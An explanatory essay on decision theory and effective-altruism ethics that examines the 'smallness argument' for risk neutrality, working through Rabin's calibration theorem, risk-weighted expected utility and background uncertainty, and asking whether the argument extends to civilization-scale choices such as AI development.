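# The smallness argument for altruistic risk neutrality, and why it fails for civilization-scale bets

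## What is the smallness argument and where does it come from?

The smallness argument is an argument in decision theory and ethics about how much risk an altruist should take. It holds that someone who wants the world to contain as much good as possible should nearly always pick the option with the highest expected good, even if she values good with diminishing returns, because anything she can do is tiny compared with everything else of value in the world. The argument developed in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and working time, and philosophers have since made parts of it more precise.

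### The basic terms

Suppose a health official can fund one of two programmes. One will save 500 lives for certain. The other has a one-half chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability, which is 500 lives for both programmes. A person is *risk neutral* if she ranks options by expected value alone, so a risk-neutral official would be indifferent between the two programmes but would choose the gamble if it could save 1,001 lives. She would also accept a much smaller chance of success if enough lives were at stake. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an article on the website utilitarianism.net, compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second option will very probably save nobody, but its expected value is ten lives.

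Many people would take the certain 500. One possible explanation is that they think each extra life adds slightly less to the value of the result than the one before. A scale that works this way is a *concave valuation*, written u, and its graph rises less and less steeply. If u is the square root, for example, the certain programme scores √500, about 22.4, and the gamble scores half of √1,000, about 15.8. The gamble would have to offer 2,000 lives for an official with this valuation to think it as good as the certain 500.

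Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, an agent should maximize the expected value of a utility function u, but the theory does not specify the shape of u. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, even a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total welfare, could in principle let u be any increasing function of that total. So risk neutrality about good does not follow from expected utility theory alone and needs a further argument.

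The calculation above also treated the lives at stake as the only good things in the world. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a better model in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which splits the payoff of any choice into what the option itself yields and a background payoff that does not depend on the choice. In his example, a young person choosing a fund for her retirement account ultimately cares about her total net worth at 65, so the fund's return is one component and all her other assets are the background. For an altruist, the background is all the good and bad in the world that does not depend on the choice at hand, called *background value* and written W. The altruist is usually very unsure how much background value there is.

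Suppose the official's problem includes a background W worth a million lives, which is absurdly low, and the same square root applies to the total. The gamble then has to offer only 1,001 lives, rather than 2,000, to beat the certain 500. Her valuation still follows the same curve, but the background moves her to a part of it that is almost straight.

### Money and moral value

People have used this reasoning to support two claims, often without separating them. The first is about money, and says that a charitable donor should value $1,000 for certain as much as a one-in-ten chance of $10,000. The second is about moral value, and says that an altruist should value saving 500 lives for certain as much as a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

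These claims involve two curves. The first relates dollars to the good they do, and its shape is an empirical matter. It flattens when the best projects run out or when a charity has already hired its best staff. The second relates the good done to how much that good counts morally, and facts about charities can't settle its shape. A donor can hold that every life counts the same and still refuse to gamble with a billion dollars, because the last hundred million would save fewer lives than the first. Another donor can think vaccines save lives at a constant cost and still be risk-averse about the number of lives saved.

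"Small" also means something different in each claim. In the money claim, a donor is small if her gift is small compared with the other funding for her cause. In the moral claim, she is small if her impact is small compared with all the value in the world, which is a much easier condition to meet. Someone who pays for nearly all of her village library is a very large donor by the first measure and a negligible one by the second.

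### How altruists came to the argument

An earlier, related argument is about how to split donations and doesn't involve risk. In *Giving your all*, published in *Slate* in January 1997, the economist Steven Landsburg advised people to give everything to a single cause. He reasoned that unless you are extremely rich, the cause that is most urgent before your gift will still be most urgent after it, so your second hundred dollars should go to the same cause as the first.

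Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to risk in January 2012. According to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*, he was then director of careers research at the organisation, which advises people on careers that do good. In 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* he imagined Sam, a software engineer at Google tempted to start a company. Shulman drew on data the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward had collected on thousands of American startups with venture capital. Founding teams earned $9.2 million on average, but in two thirds of the companies the founders' shares ended up worth less than $1 million. That average is misleading for somebody who will spend the money on himself. Economists measure how sharply a valuation curves by its *relative risk aversion*, a number that is 0 for a straight line, 1 for a logarithm and higher for more cautious people. Hall and Woodward found that the same gamble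 is worth a guaranteed $2.0 million at a relative risk aversion of 1, $0.9 million at 2 and $0.6 million at 3.

Sam also gives to charity, and Shulman thought the discount mostly disappears for those gifts. A tenth pair of shoes does Sam little good, but a tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child. So long as his gifts do not become huge relative to the cause, Sam can often value $1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of $10,000 equally, which makes a risky career more attractive to him than to a colleague who gives nothing away. This is the money claim with its smallness condition, and Shulman does not discuss the step from vaccinated children to moral value. Brian Tomasik later called the essay "seminal" among effective altruists in Reducing Suffering's *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup*.

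Tomasik's own essay mixes the two claims more visibly. Tomasik (2013) began with a claim about moral value, that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, however the donor feels about it. He then moved directly to advice about money, saying that altruists can take riskier careers than other people and should give to one charity. His reasons why neutrality is "never completely true" all concern money. He thought an animal charity with a budget of about $1 million could use another few hundred thousand dollars with roughly constant returns, but a startup charity could not. He also guessed that $1 billion in his own hands would do perhaps 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million, well short of 1,000 times. These reasons don't affect the claim that ten animals count ten times as much as one, which Tomasik simply held. Because people who already value good linearly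 don't need the smallness argument for moral value, it is of interest for people who don't.

Paul Christiano, another early writer on the question, examined the argument for risk-neutral investing in 2013 and came to doubt it. According to Tomasik, Christiano's objection was that when a donor's investments do well, other donors' investments tend to do well too, so charities need her money less. Tomasik agreed but doubted that the effect was huge.

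Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours publicly applied the size condition in 2022, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had defended enormous financial risks on the ground that he meant to give the money away. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin leaned towards taking a certain $1 billion over a 10% chance of $15 billion. If both sums were a thousand times smaller, he would take the gamble, because $15 million spread over some years would add less than 1% to the funding of the fields he most wanted to support.

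Some defences of risk neutrality about moral value don't depend on the altruist being small. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences*, argued that risk aversion is unjustified when a person's preferences are purely altruistic. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, found the usual arguments for maximizing expected value too weak to defeat risk-averse alternatives. Zhao instead argued that, over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer that we choose the option with the highest expected value every time. These arguments have their own difficulties, but unlike the smallness argument, they would not fail merely because someone's choices were large.

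### The argument in premises

Put in terms of moral value, the argument runs as follows.

1. What matters is the total amount of good in the world.
2. The possible effects of my choice are tiny beside that total.
3. How well my choice turns out is independent of how much value the rest of the world contains.
4. My valuation of the total is a smooth curve, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch.

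Therefore I should choose, almost exactly, as if I were maximizing expected good.

Premise 1 specifies what the curve applies to. Premise 2 ensures that a choice moves the total only a short way along the curve, and premise 3 rules out bets that pay off mainly where the curve is flat or mainly where it is steep. By premise 4, the curve is almost straight over that short distance, and on a straight line only expected value matters. The altruist can therefore keep her concave valuation, but it makes almost no difference to what she should do.

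The list also leaves out the assumption that she ranks options by the expected value of u. Snowden was replying to the philosopher Lara Buchak, who has defended theories on which a rational person may dislike risk itself, apart from any curve in her valuation. For such a person, showing that u is nearly straight is not enough to establish risk neutrality. Tarsney argues that if an agent is uncertain enough about W, many good bets *stochastically dominate* the alternatives, which means that they give at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. If he is right, we may not need the expected value of u at all for ordinary bets.

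Ordinary donors reject the first premise more often than any other, sometimes without noticing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, describe people who split their gifts between charities, or who prefer fighting poverty to reducing the risk of human extinction, even when the alternative has greater expected value. These people cite risk aversion as their reason, but the paper points out that this explains their choices only if they are averse to risk in the difference they themselves make. If the health official wants above all to be sure that *she* saved somebody, she ignores the million lives in the background and again demands 2,000. Premise 1 concerns whether a benevolent person can reasonably care in that way.

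Christiano objects to premise 3, and the objection also suggests an investment strategy. If money does more good in some possible futures than in others, an altruist may be able to choose investments that pay off in just those futures. Premise 4 raises the mathematical question of how close the curve is to a straight line for a given valuation and stake.

Most of the hard cases concern premise 2. How large a bet can be before the curve's bend affects the decision depends on what "effect" and "total" mean. An act with a one-in-a-billion chance of deciding humanity's future will almost certainly change nothing, but the two futures it might decide between differ enormously in value, so it is not obvious whether the bet is small. And if the total includes any value that exists elsewhere in the universe, even the fate of human civilization might be a small part of it.

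Sam and the health official fit the premises fairly well. It is much less clear that a company developing advanced AI does, or a state deciding how fast to let such companies go. If their choices noticeably change the chance of an AI catastrophe, the outcomes they are choosing between may differ by an amount comparable to everything humanity will ever have. Imagine a coin toss that triples all the value in the world on heads and destroys it on tails. Its expected value is one and a half times what we have now, so a risk-neutral agent accepts it. An agent who ranks gambles by the expected square root of total value scores the toss at about 0.87, against 1 for leaving things alone, and refuses it. Yet these two agents would agree about almost every charitable gift they ever made. One company among several may shift the odds very little, however, since its rivals could well build much the same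 thing if it stopped. Whether the smallness argument applies to AI developers and governments therefore depends on how much a single one of them can change, and the argument, which was made for donors, does not settle that.

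## Why is a concave valuation almost linear over small stakes?

Premise 4 of the smallness argument relies on the fact that a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. How short depends on the curve and can be worked out with a little calculus.

Suppose an altruist faces an unknown background value W and can take a small bet X, such as a one-half chance of saving 1,000 lives. X is independent of W, so she would learn nothing from its outcome about how good the rest of the world is. If she takes the bet, the total good in the world is W + X, and she values her prospects at E[u(W + X)], where E is the expected value.

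### The penalty for risk shrinks with the square of the stake

Write u′(W) for the slope of her valuation, which is how much one extra unit of good counts when the total is W. Write u″(W) for the rate at which the slope changes. For a concave valuation, u″ is negative. For a small X, the usual approximation of a smooth curve near a point (a Taylor expansion) gives

u(W + X) ≈ u(W) + u′(W)·X + ½·u″(W)·X².

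Now take expected values. Because X and W are independent, the expected value of a product such as u′(W)·X is just the two expected values multiplied together:

E[u(W + X)] ≈ E[u(W)] + E[u′(W)]·E[X] + ½·E[u″(W)]·E[X²].

E[u(W)] is the same whatever she chooses, so she can ignore it. The middle term is a positive constant times the expected value of the bet. Risk matters only through the last term, which contains the average squared payoff. If she halves every payoff, E[X] halves but E[X²] falls to a quarter. As the stakes shrink, the last term therefore shrinks faster than the middle one, and she ends up ranking options by expected value.

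The argument uses independence only to split the expected value of u′(W)·X into the product E[u′(W)]·E[X]. If X tended to pay off in worlds where u′(W) is low, as in Christiano's objection to premise 3, the middle term would also include a correction for that correlation. Making the bet smaller wouldn't help, because the correction would shrink only in proportion to E[X].

We can also ask which certain amount she would value as highly as the bet. This *sure equivalent* is approximately

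E[X] − ½·A·Var(X), where A = −E[u″(W)] / E[u′(W)].

Var(X) is the variance, the average squared distance of the payoff from its expected value. A measures how sharply the valuation bends relative to its slope. If W is known, multiplying A by W gives the relative risk aversion from the previous section. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, worked out this local measure for valuations of money and related it to the risk premium, the amount by which the sure equivalent falls short of the expected value.

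It follows that if a bet has a positive expected gain, someone with a smooth valuation should accept a sufficiently scaled-down copy of it. For example, a person with a logarithmic valuation of her wealth accepts a coin toss that loses $10 or wins $11 if she owns more than $110. This limit result assumes expected utility and a u that we can differentiate twice. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, credit it to Kenneth Arrow as well as to Pratt.

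### Eight billion lives

Suppose an altruist values the total number of lives logarithmically, against a background of 8 billion. Her absolute risk aversion, A, is then 1 divided by 8 billion. A one-half chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 500 lives and a variance of 250,000, since both outcomes are 500 from the mean. Her risk premium is approximately half the variance times A, or about 0.000016 lives, so she would accept about 499.999984 lives saved for certain in place of the gamble.

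More caution makes little difference. With a relative risk aversion of 10, the shortfall is about 0.00016 lives, and it would reach a whole life only at a value of around 64,000. Hall and Woodward went no higher than 3. The shortfall grows with the square of the stake. At the original risk aversion, a one-half chance of saving a million lives has a shortfall of about 16 lives, a million times that of the original gamble but still a tiny part of the 500,000 she expects to save. Uncertainty about the background W doesn't change much either. If W is equally likely to be 4 billion or 12 billion, the shortfall on the original gamble rises from 0.000016 to 0.000026.

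Eight billion lives is only a stand-in for total value. Good and bad might nearly cancel, or the total might be negative. The logarithm is undefined for a negative total, and relative risk aversion doesn't mean much in either case. The expansion still works for other valuations, but it depends on A. Someone whose valuation bends very sharply around the actual total could be quite cautious about 1,000 lives, and the calculus so far doesn't rule that out.

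### Rabin's calibration theorem

People behave as if A were large. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of an American bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million. 71% of them turned down a hypothetical coin toss to lose $500 or win $550. A client with $10 million would need a relative risk aversion of about 1,800 for the curve in her valuation to explain her refusal.

Matthew Rabin showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that curvature this strong can't persist over much of a person's valuation without absurd results. *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2017) introduces the problem with a simpler example from Hansson (1988). Suppose a person, however rich she is, is indifferent between $1 for certain and a one-half chance of $3. Then the next dollar is worth as much to her as the following two together. In the simplest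 valuation that fits, each dollar is worth about 0.618 times the one before, because 0.618 + 0.618² = 1. Even an endless supply of dollars would then be worth only about 2.6 times as much to her as the first. So she prefers $1 for certain to a one-in-four chance of $1 million, or of any other sum.

Rabin's theorem is more general. He assumes that a person maximizes expected utility, that her u depends on her final wealth, that u is concave, and that she turns down a particular small bet at every level of wealth. He doesn't assume a formula for u, or even that u is smooth. Suppose the bet is a coin toss that loses $100 or wins $110, and let r be the value to her of the last $100 she already owns.

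Because she refuses the bet now, the next $110 is worth at most r to her. She would also refuse it if she were $110 richer, so the $110 after that is worth at most as much as the $100 just below it. That $100 is the upper part of the first $110, and because the curve is concave, it is worth at most 10/11 of the whole $110. Each further $110 is likewise worth at most 10/11 of the one before, so no prize, however large, is worth more than r(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r to her.

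For losses, the values rise. Her refusal at any point means that the $100 below it is worth at least as much to her as the $110 above it. Because the curve is concave, that $110 is worth at least 1.1 times the hundred that starts $100 above the point. So each hundred she loses is worth at least 1.1 times the hundred she lost two steps earlier. The values are at least r, r, 1.1r, 1.1r, 1.21r, 1.21r and so on, and the first ten add up to at least 12.2r.

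Losing $1,000 lowers her valuation by at least 12.2r, and no prize can raise it by more than 11r. She must therefore refuse any coin toss that might lose her $1,000, however large the prize.

Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorm*, calculates how fast the value of money would have to fall for a person to turn down a bet that loses $10 or wins $11, however wealthy she is. An extra dollar would have to be worth less than one ten-thousandth as much to her once she is $2,100 richer.

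Refusal at every level of wealth is a strong assumption, so Rabin also gave a version with a much weaker one. Suppose that the person refuses the lose-$100, win-$110 bet only at levels of wealth up to $300,000, and that she now has $290,000. Then she must refuse a coin toss that loses $2,000 or wins $12 million. The same reasoning explains why. The first $10,000 of winnings is worth at most 11r. After that, the curve is so flat that each extra dollar is worth at most 0.0000017r. A concave curve never gets steeper again, so the rest of the $12 million adds at most about 20.5r. The whole prize is therefore worth at most about 31.5r, while losing $2,000 lowers her valuation by at least 31.9r.

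In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Paul Samuelson had already discussed a related puzzle about people who refuse a favourable bet but agree to a long enough series of them. One such bet is a coin toss that loses $100 or wins $200. A person who would refuse it at any level of wealth must refuse the last toss in a series of 100, whatever she has won so far. She must then also refuse the toss before it, and so on back to the first. Yet the whole series wins $5,000 on average and has only about one chance in 2,300 of losing money.

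### From dollars to lives

Rabin's proof works for any unit, not only dollars. Suppose the health official prefers saving 500 lives for certain to a one-half chance of saving 1,050, and would do so however much other good there was in the world. Relative to having already saved the 500, the gamble has equal chances of losing 500 lives and gaining 550, which is Rabin's bet with the stakes multiplied by five. She must then also prefer saving 5,000 people for certain to a one-half chance of saving everyone alive.

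The theorem still applies if she doesn't know W, because averaging a concave valuation over the possible values of W gives another concave curve.

The limited version is even harder to escape with lives than with money. A person might say that she would stop refusing small bets if she became a few thousand dollars richer, and for many people this would be a real change. With a lose-100, gain-110 bet in lives, the official would have to stop refusing somewhere within a range of about 12,000 lives. The world's population grows by far more than that every day, so if the official's caution came from her view of the total, it would have to disappear within a day.

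One exception is a kink, where the valuation suddenly becomes flatter. If she cares a great deal about the total not falling below some target, and the world is exactly at that target, she could refuse small bets without absurd results elsewhere. But a concave curve can't have a kink at every point, and she would need to know that W was exactly at this one.

### A paradox about people, or advice to altruists

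Most economists have read the theorem as a problem for expected utility as a description of behaviour, because people seem to turn down small favourable bets but don't turn down large, extremely favourable ones. Rabin suspected that people turn down the small bets because of *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss from one's present position more sharply than an equal gain.

Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, offered 77 students in Rotterdam a coin toss that would lose €10 or win €11, and 88% refused. The students valued money linearly over such amounts, so curvature explained none of the refusals. They weighted a loss about twice as much as a gain. The study also compared two choices with nearly identical final sums, one described as a possible loss after a payment and the other as a choice between gains. In the first, 78% played safe, compared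 with 62% in the second. *Rabin's Paradox for Health Outcomes* (2019) directly tests the paradox with health in place of money and concludes that it may have pervasive implications there too.

It is less clear whether people refuse such bets at *all* levels of wealth. Harrison and colleagues gave 590 students in Georgia 28 choices each between a safe amount, which varied from $15 to $135, and a slightly better gamble. The estimated chance that a student chose the safe amount fell from 68% at $15 to 33% at $135, so Harrison and colleagues concluded that the paradox had no empirical basis in this population. By contrast, in a 2013 experiment by Cox and others, reviewed by Bleichrodt and colleagues, most of the 41 German students refused to risk €100 for €110 on top of sums from €3,000 to €110,000, though they knew they would probably never play the bets for real.

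The theorem can also be used to argue about how people *should* choose, and the experiments hardly matter to that argument. Bleichrodt and colleagues accept this reading too, and say that preferences ought to be close to risk neutral for small stakes. For altruists, this means that caution about small altruistic stakes can't come from a concave view of total good, unless they would also choose saving 5,000 people for certain over an even chance of saving everyone.

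The caution may still be justified, but it must come from another source. She may dislike risk itself and give extra weight to bad outcomes, or she may care about the good that she personally does. There are also more ordinary reasons for caution. A commenter in *Rabin's Paradox*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that real bets have transaction costs and that a stranger who offers you a good one may be a swindler. A donor who suspects that a charity has exaggerated its chance of success is right to be wary, but she should deal with this by lowering the probability. She can then rank her options by expected value as before.

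### Final wealth or income?

The most direct challenge to Rabin concerned the assumption that utility depends on final wealth. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, pointed out that the axioms of expected utility don't specify what the prizes are. They could be levels of final wealth or amounts of *income*, meaning changes from where the person started. Economists who study auctions usually assume income. If u applies to income, refusing the same bet at every level of wealth is no longer surprising, because wealth doesn't enter into the calculation. The refusals reveal the curve's shape only near zero income, so they don't start the chain of falling values.

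Cox and Sadiraj gave an example of such a valuation. A person who holds it demands at least $149 to risk losing $100 on a coin toss, so she refuses Rabin's bet at every level of wealth. She would risk $1,680 for a prize of $3,412, which isn't absurd. Cox and Sadiraj agreed that the absurd conclusions do follow if u applies to final wealth, and gave their own short proof. They also argued that if we assume instead that people prefer a certain sum to a slightly favourable gamble around it, whatever the size of the sum, similar absurdities follow for any theory with a concave valuation of gains. That includes prospect theory, the leading theory that incorporates loss aversion. In one case, a person would take $6,000 for certain over a gamble with a 36% chance of $4,000 and a 64% chance of any amount, however large.

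Wakker thought this defence conceded the point in dispute. He argued that utility of income is prospect theory's *reference dependence* under another name: people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, and the reference point moves. Leaving a person's initial wealth out of the notation is harmless because it is fixed, but a reference point can shift from one choice to the next while the final results stay the same. She might choose differently with $5 in her pocket and $15 in her hand than with $10 in each. Wakker accepted that people behave like this, but he considered it irrational and didn't want to call it "expected utility". He rejected the counter-charge because its starting assumption was implausible. On the standard estimates for prospect theory, people stop preferring the certain sum in the small version of the bet once it reaches about $15.

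I think it is fair to say that the two sides disagree about the label more than the mathematics.

Both accept what follows when u applies to final wealth, and premise 1 puts the altruist in that position, because the total good in the world plays the role of final wealth for her. To avoid those consequences as Cox and Sadiraj do, she would have to value changes from some baseline instead. Suppose the official learns that an earlier programme of hers has already saved 500 people. Her choice of what to fund next could then depend on whether she counts those people as part of the baseline or as part of what is now at stake, even though this doesn't change who would live or die under each programme.

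## Does the argument hold for someone who dislikes risk itself?

Suppose the health official accepts all of this but stays cautious. She agrees that each life counts as much as the last, so her valuation u is a straight line. She still prefers saving 500 people for certain to an even chance of saving 1,000, because she doesn't want to gamble with lives. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this preference when u is a straight line, but several rival theories do.

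### Weights that depend on rank

John Quiggin proposed rank-dependent utility in 1982, and in 1987 Menahem Yaari published a "dual theory" in which people value money linearly and all their caution comes from how they treat probabilities. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak defended a theory of the same family, risk-weighted expected utility, as an account of rational choice. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes the weight of an outcome in her theory as depending on its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better.

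To apply the theory, put the possible results in order from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ. Start with the worst result and add each step up, multiplied by a weight:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Here Pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as well as uᵢ, and r is a function that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) < p for every p between 0 and 1, improvements on the worst case get less weight than their probability, and the agent is risk-averse. Buchak's running example is r(p) = p².

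The worst result of the official's gamble is 0 lives and the chance of reaching 1,000 is one half, so the gamble is worth (½)² × 1,000 = 250 lives to her. The prize would have to be 2,000 lives to match the certain 500, which is also what the official with the square-root valuation required when she ignored the rest of the world.

Shrinking the stakes doesn't bring her closer to risk neutrality. She values an even chance of saving two people at half a life, which is half its expected value, and she applies the same discount at every scale. Unlike the penalty from a smooth curve, hers shrinks only in proportion to the stake, so premise 4 doesn't affect it. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, call p² "pretty extreme", since a person who used it and valued dollars linearly would refuse a coin toss that loses $100 or wins $299.

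The best-known reason to think such caution rational is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, choosing the riskier option means trading an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Expected utility theory therefore rules out this pair of preferences, whatever the shape of u. Buchak's theory allows it. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have values of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², the certain million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.9901, while the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.0121.

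Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies the idea to altruism. Consequentialism ranks outcomes by how much good they contain, but it doesn't specify how to choose when we are unsure which outcome an act will bring about. Pettigrew thinks expected utility is only one candidate rule for such choices. In his example, someone who values every unit of a good equally chooses between 30 units for certain and a 50% chance of 100. He expects most people to find choosing the certain 30 permissible, and with r(p) = p² the gamble is worth only 25.

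On one view that Pettigrew discusses, each person uses her own attitude to risk when making a moral choice. On another, everyone should use an attitude that reflects those of the people the choice will affect. That attitude would be cautious, since most populations are risk-averse on the whole.

### The same bet in an uncertain world

In these examples, only the results of the gamble are at stake. An altruist who accepts premise 1 can't treat those results as all that is at stake, and Buchak's theory doesn't let her either.

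Thoma and Weisberg show that a gamble's risk-weighted value can depend on how we group its results. With r(p) = p², a gamble with three equally likely results worth 0, 1 and 2 has a value of 5/9. If we combine the two lower results into one and give it their own risk-weighted value of 1/4, the gamble's value falls to 4/9. Expected utility theory gives the same answer however we group the results. Because risk-weighted theory doesn't, Buchak requires people to apply it to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything they care about. For our altruist, a final outcome is a total, W + X.

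Let G(w) be the probability that background value is at least w, and let f(w) be its probability density. When W can take any value in a range, the risk-weighted value of the world is a constant plus the area under the curve r(G(w)). Now add a small bet X that is independent of W. The chance that the total reaches w becomes

P(W + X ≥ w) = E[G(w − X)] ≈ G(w) + f(w)·E[X],

because a gain of x lifts over the level w just those worlds that were within x below it. The weighted probability r(G(w)) therefore rises by about r′(G(w))·f(w)·E[X], where r′ is the slope of r. Adding this up over all levels gives

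gain ≈ E[X] · ∫ r′(G(w))·f(w) dw = E[X] · ∫₀¹ r′(p) dp = E[X] · (r(1) − r(0)) = E[X].

The middle step replaces each level w by its rank, p = G(w). The integral is then the plain average of r′ over all ranks, which is 1 because r rises from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0 to 1. So the gamble that was worth 250 lives on its own is now worth about 500.

The function r(p) = p², whose slope is 2p, illustrates this. If the world turns out nearly as badly as it could, p is close to 1 and an extra life gets a weight of almost 2. The weight is 1 in a middling world and almost 0 in the very best worlds. When the official judged the programme alone, its failure ranked at the bottom and its success at the top. Now the ranking depends on wars, epidemics, harvests and everything else that determines W. The programme succeeds as often in bad worlds as in good ones, so its successes get the average weight, which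 is 1.

The approximation is very good. If W is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 12 billion lives, an exact calculation gives 500 lives minus about 0.00003 of a life. The official still dislikes risk. If W follows a bell curve, the p² weighting lowers the value of the world by about 0.56 standard deviations, but the reduction is almost the same whatever she chooses, because one more small independent gamble hardly widens the spread.

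If u is also concave, the gain from a small independent bet is E[X] multiplied by a weighted average of the slope of u. That average is the same for every such bet, so someone who has a concave u and also dislikes risk itself still ranks these bets by expected value.

This result depends entirely on her uncertainty about W, whereas the argument about curves holds even for someone who knows W exactly. A risk-weighted official who knew that W was 8 billion would still value the gamble at 250. If she knew only that W lay within a range of 1,000 lives, with every level in the range equally likely, she would value it at 333. With a range of 10,000 lives, she would value it at about 476. But nobody knows the total value of the world to within 10,000 lives, and she doesn't need an estimate of W to use the result.

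The derivation fails in three cases. First, it needs r to be smooth. Someone who cares only about the worst possible total has an r that stays at 0 and jumps to 1 at certainty, so an independent gamble that might save nobody is worth nothing to her. Second, it fails if an agent gives a large probability to one exact value of W, because at that value she would judge the gamble much as she would judge it alone. Third, bets that succeed more often in good worlds than in bad ones don't get the average weight.

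The background also leaves in place a different kind of caution, an aversion to not knowing what the probabilities are. Laeven and Stadje (2023), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, add this aversion to the weighting of probabilities. Suppose the official thinks the chance of success is between 30% and 70% and, as a matter of principle, plans for the worst probability in the range. The background averages out her rank weights, but she still plans for 30%, so she values the gamble at about 300 lives.

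Thoma and Weisberg report Buchak's own remark that, on some plausible assumptions, people who follow her theory and people who maximize expected utility make nearly the same choices once they take everything into account. They turn this into an objection to her theory. They rework the Allais gambles for a person whose life could also turn out better or worse for many other reasons, with a spread so small that $1 million is worth five standard deviations. With r(p) = p², the "safe" million now scores 0.887 and the gamble 0.900, so she no longer has the preference for the safe million that motivated the theory. They tried other powers of p and found none that restored the usual pattern of choices at that spread. At half the spread some powers do, but only if she is sure, to more than twenty decimal places, that bad luck won't leave her worse off by the equivalent of the million.

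Thoma and Weisberg present this as a problem for a theory of ordinary caution, and they allow that other shapes of r might do better. But it helps the smallness argument, because it shows that even a stake of five standard deviations can be small enough for risk-weighting to have little effect on a choice, although this isn't guaranteed for every gamble of that size.

### Rabin's critique beyond expected utility

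Rabin's theorem, as he stated it, doesn't apply to someone who judges each bet in isolation and whose caution comes entirely from r. If r(p) = p² and u is linear, then at every level of wealth she refuses a coin toss that risks $100 to win $110. This doesn't commit her to absurd refusals at larger stakes, because she accepts any coin toss whose prize is more than three times the possible loss.

*Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that Rabin's reasoning also applies to many other alternatives to expected utility. A 2006 draft with the same title explains the mechanism. A smooth theory of choice looks like expected utility near any one gamble, with a *local utility* curve that may differ from one gamble to the next. Rabin's proof can link many refusals together because they all bend the same curve, which doesn't work if each refusal can bend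 a different one.

Safra and Segal (2006) therefore add conditions on how the local curves relate to each other. One is that the caution in a local curve doesn't increase as wealth rises. Another is that caution at a given level of wealth doesn't fall as the gamble as a whole gets better. They also assume that people dislike any added spread that leaves the average unchanged. For a broad class of theories, either condition, or the exact opposite of either, is then enough to produce results as strange as Rabin's. An expected utility maximizer who refuses to risk $100 for $110 over a wealth range of only $30,000 must, at the top of that range, refuse a gamble with a 1-in-1,700 chance of losing $30,000 and otherwise a $1 million win. Their theorem extends such results to the other theories with modest changes to the sums or the odds.

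This theorem doesn't cover rank-dependent theories, because their local curves have kinks. Safra and Segal use background risk to cover them. According to Mu and colleagues' summary, the published result applies to any risk-averse preference whose value changes smoothly as we mix a little of one gamble into another. If someone with such a preference refuses a small favourable gamble *under every background risk*, she must also refuse extremely favourable large ones.

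The risk-weighted official avoids this problem because she refuses the small gamble only under some backgrounds. She accepts it when W is as uncertain as it really is. To keep refusing it, she would also need a sharply curved u, which would again lead to the absurd conclusions Rabin derived.

Probability weighting has its own calibration problem, which Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2008) illustrate with 19 pairs of lotteries in *Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision under Risk?* In pair i, the riskier lottery has i chances in 20 of paying $40 and otherwise pays nothing. The safer one has i − 1 chances in 20 of paying $40 and two chances in 20 of paying $10, and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected value is $1 lower. Suppose a person who values money linearly prefers the safer lottery in all 19 pairs.

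The function r can be read as giving a weight to each successive twentieth of probability. She prefers the safer lottery in pair i only if twentieth i + 1 has at least three times the weight of twentieth i. So the weights at least triple 19 times in a row, and the first ten twentieths together have at most 1/(3¹⁰ + 1), or 1/59,050, of the total weight. Their combined weight is the weight she gives to an even chance of a prize, so she prefers $100 for certain to an even chance of $5.9 million.

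A person with a concave valuation and no probability weighting could make the same 19 choices without any absurd result, as long as she values $10 at more than half as much as $40. Rabin's pattern of refusals, in turn, causes no problem for Yaari's theory. Cox and colleagues therefore call the two critiques dual, and they show that a theory that combines a concave valuation with probability weighting is open to both.

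How much this matters depends on whether anyone has the pattern, which the paper tests with experiments. Someone with r(p) = p² doesn't have it, because she is indifferent in the first pair and takes the riskier lottery in the other 18. An altruist who counts the rest of the world takes the riskier lottery every time, for the extra dollar or life.

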